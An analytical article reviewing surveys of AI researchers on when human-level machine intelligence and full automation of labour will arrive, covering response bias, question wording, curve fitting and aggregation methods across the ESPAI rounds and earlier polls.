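Vincent Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford, gave the same questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. They used the older, less demanding definition of HLMI, under which a machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. They coined the term HLMI because "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were already associated with particular camps. They later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

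Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. They gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, or ticked "never". The years in the table are medians.

| Group | Leaning, as Müller and Bostrom describe it | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | Mostly theorists, often critical of claims that progress will be easy | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
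| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | Committed to general AI as the goal; most do technical work | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | Published AI researchers | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | Mostly technical, senior and older, with many in the US | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
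| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median for the even-chance year was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' own median. They supplied 42% of the replies, partly because they knew the organisers, who had hosted their conference ten days earlier. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, so without the AGI attendees the overall median would have been eight to ten years later.

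The gap between the AGI attendees and the most cited authors is in the direction one would expect from selection. The two groups also differed when asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI: 46% of the AGI attendees chose whole brain emulation, the simulation of an entire brain on a computer, but none of the most cited authors did. The philosophy conference fits this explanation less well. Its attendees were supposed to be the doubters, yet their median was two years earlier than that of either the Greek researchers or the most cited authors.

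Answers also varied far more within each group than the medians did between groups. The standard deviation of the year given for a 50% chance was over a century in all four groups, mainly because a few people gave very late dates. With only 26 or 29 replies, a few different answers could have moved a median by several years. Selection by invitation could plausibly account for the whole ten-year gap at the 50% mark, but it made almost no difference at the 10% mark, where all four medians fell between 2020 and 2024.

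The groups differed more on what would follow HLMI. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median among the most cited authors was 50%. The average probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among the AGI attendees and 8% among the most cited authors.

People who ignored the invitation may have held different views from those who replied. Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, told the organisers, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." In their letter, the organisers urged people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", but they also said that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which can't have reassured people who agreed with Dreyfus. The ESPAI organisers later avoided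 this problem by describing their topic only vaguely.

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether non-respondents held different views. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from the philosophy conference put the even-chance year 55 years later than that group's median, and the two from the most-cited group put it about 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom concluded that they had found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that the sample was tiny. The three may also not represent the other 25, who still did not answer. Among the 100 most cited authors, the share who would have given 2050 or earlier could be anywhere from about 15% to about 85%, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered.

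The AI@50 vote is a reason to take seriously the worry that sceptics were less likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. At the conference 41% voted "never", but only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose "never" for the 50% mark. The AI@50 question was more demanding, and opinion may have shifted between the two polls. But pressing a button during a conference takes almost no effort, and a researcher who thinks human-level AI is a confused idea is much more likely to do that than to fill in a form about it.

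For the 90% mark, 28 people ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the medians. The median of 2075 therefore covers only people who gave a date, and it would be later if it included the others.

None of the four lists consisted of practising engineers. The questionnaire had a question about respondents' "home academic discipline" but none about their jobs. For discipline, 107 people answered computer science and six answered some other kind of engineering. Any working programmers who replied are counted among the computer scientists and can't be identified.

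### Dates that recede

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied predictions that people had published on their own initiative. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 such predictions, made since 1950, from the literature, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. He and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 as expert, a category that covered software development as well as AI research, and 33 as non-expert, from journalists, other writers and amateurs.

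The experts disagreed so widely that gaps of 50 years between their dates were common. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern. One explanation is that a date about 20 years away is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too distant for anyone to disprove it during the predictor's current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

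Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts from experts. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about human-level AI. It is also easier to predict how long hard work will take than when someone will have a new idea. They asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem then over 150 years old, would be solved, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict such dates.

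The evidence for a 20-year habit is fairly thin. Two-thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the window, and Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering "weak evidence". With only 33 non-expert predictions to compare, they would probably have missed even a 15-point difference between the groups. Sarma and colleagues, in their April 2026 review, caution that the finding rests on a limited dataset. According to Grace, the dataset contains only 11 predictions from before 1980 apart from Michie's poll. Grace also thinks that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. That would be another effect of selection, since someone who expects AI in 200 years has little reason to publish the date.

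Most polls from this period don't fit the window either. The median was 50 years ahead in Michie's poll, 31 years ahead for the Turing test at AGI-09, and about 27 years ahead in Müller and Bostrom's survey, or 37 among the most cited authors. In an appendix, Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the pattern to early expert surveys. They also note that the 2023 ESPAI median of 2047 falls inside the window, and leave open whether recent progress has ended the pattern. If experts had always predicted the same wait, the expected date would have moved 40 years later in the four decades after Michie's poll. It moved 18 years, from 2022 to 2040, and the expected wait roughly halved, although the people and the questions had also changed.

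## Surveys of authors at AI conferences, from 2016 to 2026

Up to 2013, pollsters asked attendees at different conferences different questions, so it was hard to tell whether opinion had changed. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, introduced a method that later organisers have mostly copied. In 2016, for the first round of ESPAI, they wrote to people who had published the year before at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (then called NIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

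### From a list of papers to a set of answers

Having a paper accepted is a crude but clear test of expertise. The organisers don't have to decide who counts as an expert, and enthusiasts can't take part through an open link. The 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher's team questioned conference attendees, so its sample depended more on who chose to attend.

The organisers look up each author's email address and send a personal invitation with few details about the survey. In 2016 the email did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the questions took 12 minutes. Later rounds added an advance notice and many reminders. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, describes these details in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Her team varied the payment between rounds to see what would raise the response rate. They also had test respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how people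 interpreted the questions.

Each respondent gets only part of the questionnaire, which lets the organisers ask far more questions than one person would be willing to answer in a quarter of an hour. In 2023 each respondent estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry, so each task received about 250 estimates. The forecast for HLMI is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the forecast for full automation on answers from 774. A computer assigned the questions at random, so the people who answered a given question differ from the other respondents only by chance.

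The surveys also randomise the wording of the question. Half the respondents name the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half give the probability that it will exist by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead. People who name years consistently give earlier forecasts. Random assignment reveals this effect but does not correct for any bias caused by people not responding.

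| Survey | Authors at | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Those two and four other venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| ESPAI 2024 | Leading AI venues | – | 1,580 | – | – |

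Dashes mark figures that are missing from AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 round. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2019 survey, which was run by a separate team, although two of its members had also worked on the 2016 round. The 2019 response rate overstates how many people gave usable forecasts. Of the 524 people who replied, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and the team discarded 14 more whose answers were contradictory or unintelligible. That left 296, or 11% of those invited.

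### Six steady years and a sudden drop

Between 2016 and 2022 the expected date of HLMI moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Zhang and colleagues also got 2060 in their 2019 survey, and 2058 when they reanalysed the 2016 answers by their own method. However, their target was easier than ESPAI's. They asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have produced an earlier date. Perhaps researchers had become a little more pessimistic, or perhaps they gave their general impression of when machines would match people without weighing the definition closely.

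Zhang and colleagues also contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents again, using the original definition of HLMI, to see whether individuals had changed their minds. They could match 49 of the 84 who replied to their earlier answers. As a group, these 49 had given an even chance of HLMI by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second. Their expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57 in a little over three years.

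Because the same people answered both times, the shift cannot be explained by a change in who responded. But the group had only 49 people, and the shift was not statistically significant. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, made up 14% of those who replied again and 29% of those who did not. This may partly explain why the group's first date was later than the full sample's, but not why the date then moved. The safest reading is that these researchers had not become more optimistic about HLMI, although AI had improved considerably in the meantime.

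They and their colleagues had noticed the improvement. Respondents in 2019 expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034. Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the forecast from 2016, though the original paper gave 2049. Researchers had moved this specific forecast at least 15 years earlier but left the general one unchanged.

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. In about 14 months, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, which cut the expected wait by about a third. Forecasts for specific tasks barely changed on average. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later.

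A different mix of respondents does not seem to explain the drop. The 2023 round added four publication venues to the original two, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest. Sampling chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a change that size among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times. Unlike Zhang's team, however, no one questioned the same people in both years, so the surveys cannot show how many people changed their minds or by how much.

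Compared with the 2016 survey, the 2023 results look less like general excitement. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks dated in 2016. They also expected truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants to become fully automatable later than the 2016 respondents had, though they expected this sooner for AI researchers. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023, so on that measure the 2023 researchers were slightly more cautious than those of 2016. The drop looks more like a change in respondents' overall impression of the field, since they probably do not work out a date for HLMI by combining their views on individual tasks and jobs.

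AI Impacts asked authors the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The rest of the title summarizes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 survey had nearly 1,200 more respondents.

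The result that has attracted attention is the median respondent's forecast that AI would not solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, the month the report came out, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow. By then the survey answers were 21 months old. Over the shorter interval between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier. A new survey report is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think when it is published.

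### Where people studied, how senior they are and where they work

The widest known split among authors is by region. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with a first degree from North America gave an even chance within 74. The figures were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States, the two countries with the most respondents. Grace and colleagues used the place of the first degree as a rough proxy for country of origin, and many of the Asian graduates were studying or working elsewhere by then.

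The split was much narrower for events close at hand:

| Becomes fully automatable | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 11 years |
| Surgeon | 31 years | 41 years |
| AI researcher | 109 years | 124 years |
| All occupations | 104 years | 169 years |

Both groups had seen the same self-driving trucks and gave nearly the same date for them. For the automation of every occupation, where there was much less to go on, they were 64 years apart. Oddly, the Asian graduates dated the end of all human jobs slightly before the end of their own, which is another sign that people do not check such answers against each other. (Different respondents may have answered the two questions, which would also allow it.)

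Respondents who had studied in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner in 2022 and 2023. In 2019 their expected wait was 49% shorter than that of respondents who had studied in North America, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Zhang and colleagues accounted for how they had worded the question. None of the organisers has a tested explanation for the regional gap. In 2016 it was 44 years, more than three times the 2023 drop in the headline date, so that date depends heavily on how many respondents studied in each region.

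Seniority mattered much less. In the 2016 survey, neither the number of citations nor the number of years since starting a doctorate predicted a respondent's date for HLMI. This doesn't support the idea that the most eminent researchers know something the others don't. It also somewhat weakens the complaint that conference authors are mostly young, although they are, and the median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years.

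A researcher's subfield made little difference either. In 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, asked a broader range of specialists an almost identical question. In Grace and colleagues' comparison, the median answer was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts, against 2057 for the machine-learning authors.

There is less evidence by employer. Universities employed 82% of the 2016 respondents and companies employed 21%, with some people working for both. In 2019, respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and in 2023, industry researchers replied at 61% of the overall rate.

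The under-representation of industry researchers would not by itself change the results much. Suppose 30% of the invited authors worked in industry. They would then make up about 18% of the replies. If 70% of industry researchers but only 40% of academics thought HLMI would arrive by some date, the true share among everyone invited would be 49%, and the survey would show about 45%. The error would be large only if the industry researchers who didn't reply disagreed with those who did. That is possible, because people who are too busy or too bound by secrecy to reply may have different views from colleagues who answer.

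### Who did not answer, and why

All three teams checked for such differences by looking up non-respondents. In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared a random sample of 399 non-respondents with the people who had replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. In 2019 the respondents had somewhat lower publication and citation scores, but Zhang and colleagues saw no "concerning levels of response bias". The 2023 check found larger differences in response rates. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population.

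Asian graduates replied to the 2023 survey at 84% of the overall rate. Since they expect HLMI earlier, correcting for their underrepresentation would make the survey's forecast earlier. Critics, however, have mostly suspected that the forecast is too early.

AI Impacts, which organises the survey, has links to the community of people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and that community knows about the survey and likes it. If its members reply more often than others, the results will overstate both how dangerous researchers think AI is and how soon they expect advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues raise a related worry, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Both groups tend to think advanced AI is coming, even though they disagree about whether it would be good, so an excess of either would make the forecast too early.

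AI Impacts concedes in the FAQ that people concerned about safety are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, the top answer to a question about how much thought they had given the subject. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", Grace found a median probability of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as for the whole sample.

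This is a strong reply on extinction, the subject of most of the criticism, but it is less conclusive on dates. Someone who has never thought about the social effects of superhuman machines may still have entered the field, or opened the email, because progress in AI seemed so rapid.

Other answers from 2023 also make it unlikely that alarmed researchers dominated the sample. Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up over the next five years (39%) than wanted it to slow down (35%).

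Some people refuse on principle to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. He also noted that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

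Dietterich's objection to the assumption is fair, and it applies to more than the questions about risk. Zhang and colleagues admit that the type of curve they fit to each person's answers, which ESPAI also uses, implies that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually. A respondent who thinks it may never happen can give low probabilities for every year offered, but the calculation will still turn those probabilities into a date.

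Dietterich's response appears to have been uncommon. According to the FAQ, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. With 2,778 respondents, that makes roughly 490 people, under 3% of those invited, and some of them were presumably busy. Of those who started, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Because questions were randomly assigned, most people never saw any particular version of the extinction questions, which has been misread as respondents skipping them in large numbers.

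Others may have recognised the survey from an earlier year and deleted the email. Grace knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be 10% of the non-respondents, though she doubts that figure. If it is right, they would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. Even if all of them had put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at zero, including them would have lowered the average probability only from 50% to about 46%. This supports Grace's claim that the effect would be small, but it assumes that the other 90% of the non-respondents think like the people who replied. The checks on citations, gender and employer can't establish that, which would require answers from some of the non-respondents.

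The FAQ also defends the 15% response rate, which is respectable for the field. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but surveys sent to more people had lower rates, and the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round but a response rate of 4%.

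Grace answers the charge that AI Impacts shades its results to please its funders by saying that money for the survey has been easy to find. Much of that money goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce it on purpose.

### Doubts about scaling

In the AAAI survey, published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. They could still have given early dates in ESPAI, because a researcher's probability that AGI arrives by a given year has two parts:

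chance of AGI by 2047 = chance that scaling achieves it by then + (chance that scaling does not × chance that something new does by then)

Someone who gives scaling a 15% chance belongs with the 76% in the AAAI survey. If they also give new ideas a 41% chance of succeeding by 2047 where scaling has failed, their total is 15% plus 85% of 41%, or about 50%, which puts them in the middle of the 2023 ESPAI results. Someone else might give scaling the same 15% but new ideas only 5%, for a total of 19%. Both people would be counted in the same group in the AAAI survey, though only the second is a skeptic.

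It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Todd attributes recent progress to four things: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), giving models longer to work on each answer, and better software for running them as agents. A researcher could regard the last three as a continuation of scaling or as the new ideas needed in addition to scaling. People with identical expectations about the next five years could therefore have given opposite answers to the AAAI's question.

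The AAAI figure counts against the argument that AGI will come early because companies need only build larger data centres. Most researchers in the field have rejected that argument whenever asked, including the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022, only 17% of whom thought scale would be enough for their own problems. The figure is less useful as evidence on timing. The AAAI also surveyed its own community rather than a list of authors, so its percentages can't be compared directly with ESPAI's.

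### The people a list of authors leaves out

Practising engineers are the largest group missing from these surveys. Engineers who co-authored a NeurIPS paper are eligible, but those who only keep a company's models running, build products on them or use them to maintain a bank's software are not. The published forecasts do not separate the few engineers who take part from other authors.

The list also omits researchers whose employers keep their results secret, who may include some of the people who know most about unreleased models. It leaves out people who last published two years ago, and specialists in economics or forecasting who may be better at judging how long a technology takes to mature. But it includes anyone with a paper at a qualifying conference. Grace and colleagues note that the highly cited people among their 2016 respondents included statisticians, theoretical computer scientists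 and neuroscientists, whose work may have had little to do with building general AI.

Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the answers, and Walsh's roboticists agreed closely with the machine-learning authors. These are good signs that the forecasts represent the views of published researchers in general. But all of these respondents write papers for a living or are training to do so. Doubling the number of conferences again would add thousands more of them but hardly any of the engineers who work with the models every day.

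## How survey answers become a single forecast year

The 2023 ESPAI forecast of an even chance of HLMI by 2047 was calculated from three numbers given by each of 1,714 people. Their answers varied enormously. The organisers discarded answers that made no sense, fitted a curve to each person's numbers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Other reasonable choices at these steps would have produced a different year.

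### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents to the fixed-probabilities version of a question name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while respondents to the fixed-years version give the chance by set dates. Those dates are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, but the last date for the other questions is 50 years ahead. The 40 was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

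In 2016, Grace and colleagues called the two versions of the question "logically equivalent", except that they sample different points of a person's beliefs. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 40 years should say so whether asked for a year or a probability. But in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent asked for a year put the 50% mark 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a year, the fixed-probabilities version, shortened the expected wait by 57%. In 2023 it halved the wait, from 34 years to 17.

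The 2023 headline forecast would have been 2040 if everyone had named years and 2057 if everyone had given probabilities. The published 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The difference between the question versions does not explain why the forecast moved earlier after 2022, since both rounds used both versions. Even the 34-year wait until 2057 was shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast from 2022.

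Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023 before any processing:

| Event | Years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | Chance within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 or 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

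The effect is just as clear for shop assistants. Among people who gave probabilities, the median forecast was a 50% chance that the job could be automated by 2043. About 85% of the people who named years expected the chance to reach 50% by then or earlier.

It is not clear why this happens. People without a firm view may pick a modest round number, and "20 years" gives an early forecast while "10%" gives a late one. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so it is not limited to AI researchers. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues average the two. That is sensible, but it means the 2047 forecast depends partly on the even split between the versions.

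### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

A larger gap separates two questions that look nearly identical. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour requires that people could build machines to do the work of every occupation, again at a higher standard and a lower cost than human workers. The instructions for both questions are to consider feasibility, not adoption.

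Grace and colleagues give these forecasts for the first three rounds:

| Round | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. In 2016, however, the median estimate of the chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

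Perhaps researchers have no settled opinion about events this remote and make one up when asked. Adamczewski grants that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". The forecast for full automation moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. But the HLMI forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though most of the respondents were different, so researchers seem to share at least a rough impression.

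A third way of estimating a date gives some support to the HLMI figure. Grace and colleagues also asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. At a constant rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. But HLMI requires machines to do "every task", including those in the slowest area, so the median area is a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive.

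The questions may also differ in substance. A "task" sounds narrow, with a clear end, whereas a job involves physical work, awkward customers and responsibility for mistakes. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and thought about when employers would actually replace people. Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but that clause could explain much of the gap only if many respondents expected a disaster that would delay research for decades. Physical work can't be the whole explanation either, because AI research is mostly done at a desk, yet in 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance of automating AI researchers in 50 years, ten years later than HLMI.

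The difference may instead come from what people read just before they answered. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the HLMI question comes at the start, with no examples. People who get the other question begin by estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. They then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for it, before they reach the question about full automation. The 2016 answers suggest that these earlier questions affect the final estimate. AI Impacts reports a median wait of 100 years for the job people chose themselves and 90 years for all jobs together, though the published paper gives 100 for all jobs. Many respondents probably just reused the number they had given for their chosen job.

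Someone might object that the later date is not merely a distortion, because "every task" includes the hardest job, and people who have just thought about that job may answer more carefully.

 

Respondents may also focus on one job that is hard to automate and forget how much faster research might go once machines can do nearly everything else. The chain of questions is the explanation with the most direct evidence, though it probably isn't the only cause. AI Impacts could test it by asking some people about full automation without the earlier questions about jobs, and others about HLMI after those questions.

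### From three answers to a curve

In 2023, Grace and colleagues first removed unusable answers, which were under 8% of the total. The most common faults were missing numbers and probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't shrink as the date gets later. If someone typed a date instead of a number of years, they converted it, so "2033" became ten years. They recorded "never" as 100 million years.

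Three points say nothing about the years between them, and the two versions of the question produce points in different places. To combine them, the organisers turn each person's answers into a full curve showing the chance that the event has happened by any given time. They use the gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

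Here F(t) is the chance that the event happens within t years. The scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, the shape k controls how slowly it starts to rise, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared errors as small as possible:

total error = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the person's probabilities for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃.

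A respondent who gives the median answers for HLMI puts its probability at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. With k = 1.5 and θ = 17, the curve gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

Some respondents' answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every possible set of three points. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent had put the chance at 90% within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. In terms of squared error, this is a miss of only ten percentage points, although the odds rise from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. In the worst cases the curve matched two of the points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. The curves fit the 50% point, on which the headline forecast depends, much more closely.

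The curve can also be misleading because it continues past the last answer. Suppose someone gives the median probabilities for full automation, 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 comes within about half a point of all three and reaches 50% after 158 years, in 2181, though the person gave no probability for any date after 2073. For half the respondents, a forecast such as 2116 is later than any date they were asked about, so it depends on the choice of curve.

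### From many curves to one

Grace and colleagues combine the curves by taking the average probability for each year. The obvious alternative is the median probability. A small example with three people, and straight lines between their answers, shows how the two differ:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Reaches 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 80% | 95% | 10 years |
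| Ben | 20% | 40% | 70% | about 27 years |
| Carl | 1% | 2% | 5% | more than 40 years |
| Average | 23.7% | 40.7% | 56.7% | about 32 years |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 70% | about 27 years |

The average rises 16 points between years 20 and 40, and reaches 50% after the first 9.3. That takes 9.3/16 of 20 years, or 11.7 years, so the average reaches 50% after 31.7 years. The median curve is the same as Ben's, because he is always in the middle. It rises 30 points over the same 20 years and reaches 50% after the first 10, which take 6.7 years, so the median reaches 50% after 26.7 years.

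If Carl becomes less doubtful and answers 10%, 20% and 40%, the average reaches 50% after about 23 years, nine years sooner than before. The median curve does not move, because Carl is still the most doubtful of the three. The average takes account of how strongly people disagree, so a few extreme answers can shift it, and it can give either an earlier or a later date than the median.

Averaging the years in which people expect a 50% chance would be simpler, but it fails with AI surveys because a single "never" outweighs all the other answers. The raw 2023 answers for a 50% chance of full automation have a median of 70 years and a mean of 784,000 years. The method works well in some other fields. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* finds that, for professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, averaging the values at each probability does better than averaging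 the probabilities.

The median avoids this problem. Adamczewski noticed that taking the median of the probabilities gave the same curve as taking the median of the years, but he had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves the equivalence under certain conditions. It also shows that if the experts are independent and individually well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the average, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often things happen. AI researchers are hardly independent, because they read the same papers and follow the same product launches, and nobody has shown that they are well calibrated about HLMI.

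Zhang and colleagues instead took the median k and the median θ across respondents and drew one curve from those, partly because outliers affect this method less. On their 2019 data, it gave almost the same 50% year as averaging the probabilities, but the curve was steeper, implying more confidence about when HLMI would arrive.

Another option is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average barely falls, to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%. This is attractive if people mean their small numbers literally. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents gave 0%. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme answers with milder ones and found that the ordinary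 average behaves roughly as if nobody had gone below 10% or above 90%.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with four changes. He pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers with equal weight, used the median instead of the average, replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, and showed how widely respondents disagreed.

| Analysis | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
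|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His reconstruction of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. When he analysed each question separately with his own methods, the 50% years were very similar to the published ones. The pooled forecast of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047, so nearly all of that shift must come from adding the answers about jobs.

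Switching to the median mattered more at the ends of the curve. For every event he plotted, the median curve started below the average and later overtook it, as in the example with Anna, Ben and Carl. That makes the timing look more certain in the combined forecast. He rates the numerical effect of this change as high but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is confident that the flexible curves are better, but they made almost no difference to the result. He developed these proprietary curves himself, so he had no obvious motive to play down their importance.

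The case for pooling the HLMI and full-automation answers is based on how people use the survey. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of those six would not know that a similar question had produced a date 69 years later. Pooling corrects this imbalance, but if respondents understood tasks and jobs differently, the pooled date of 2073 forecasts neither event. Adamczewski replies that the published figures already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. He has a point, although those two versions ask about the same event. Giving the HLMI and full-automation dates side by side would be safer.

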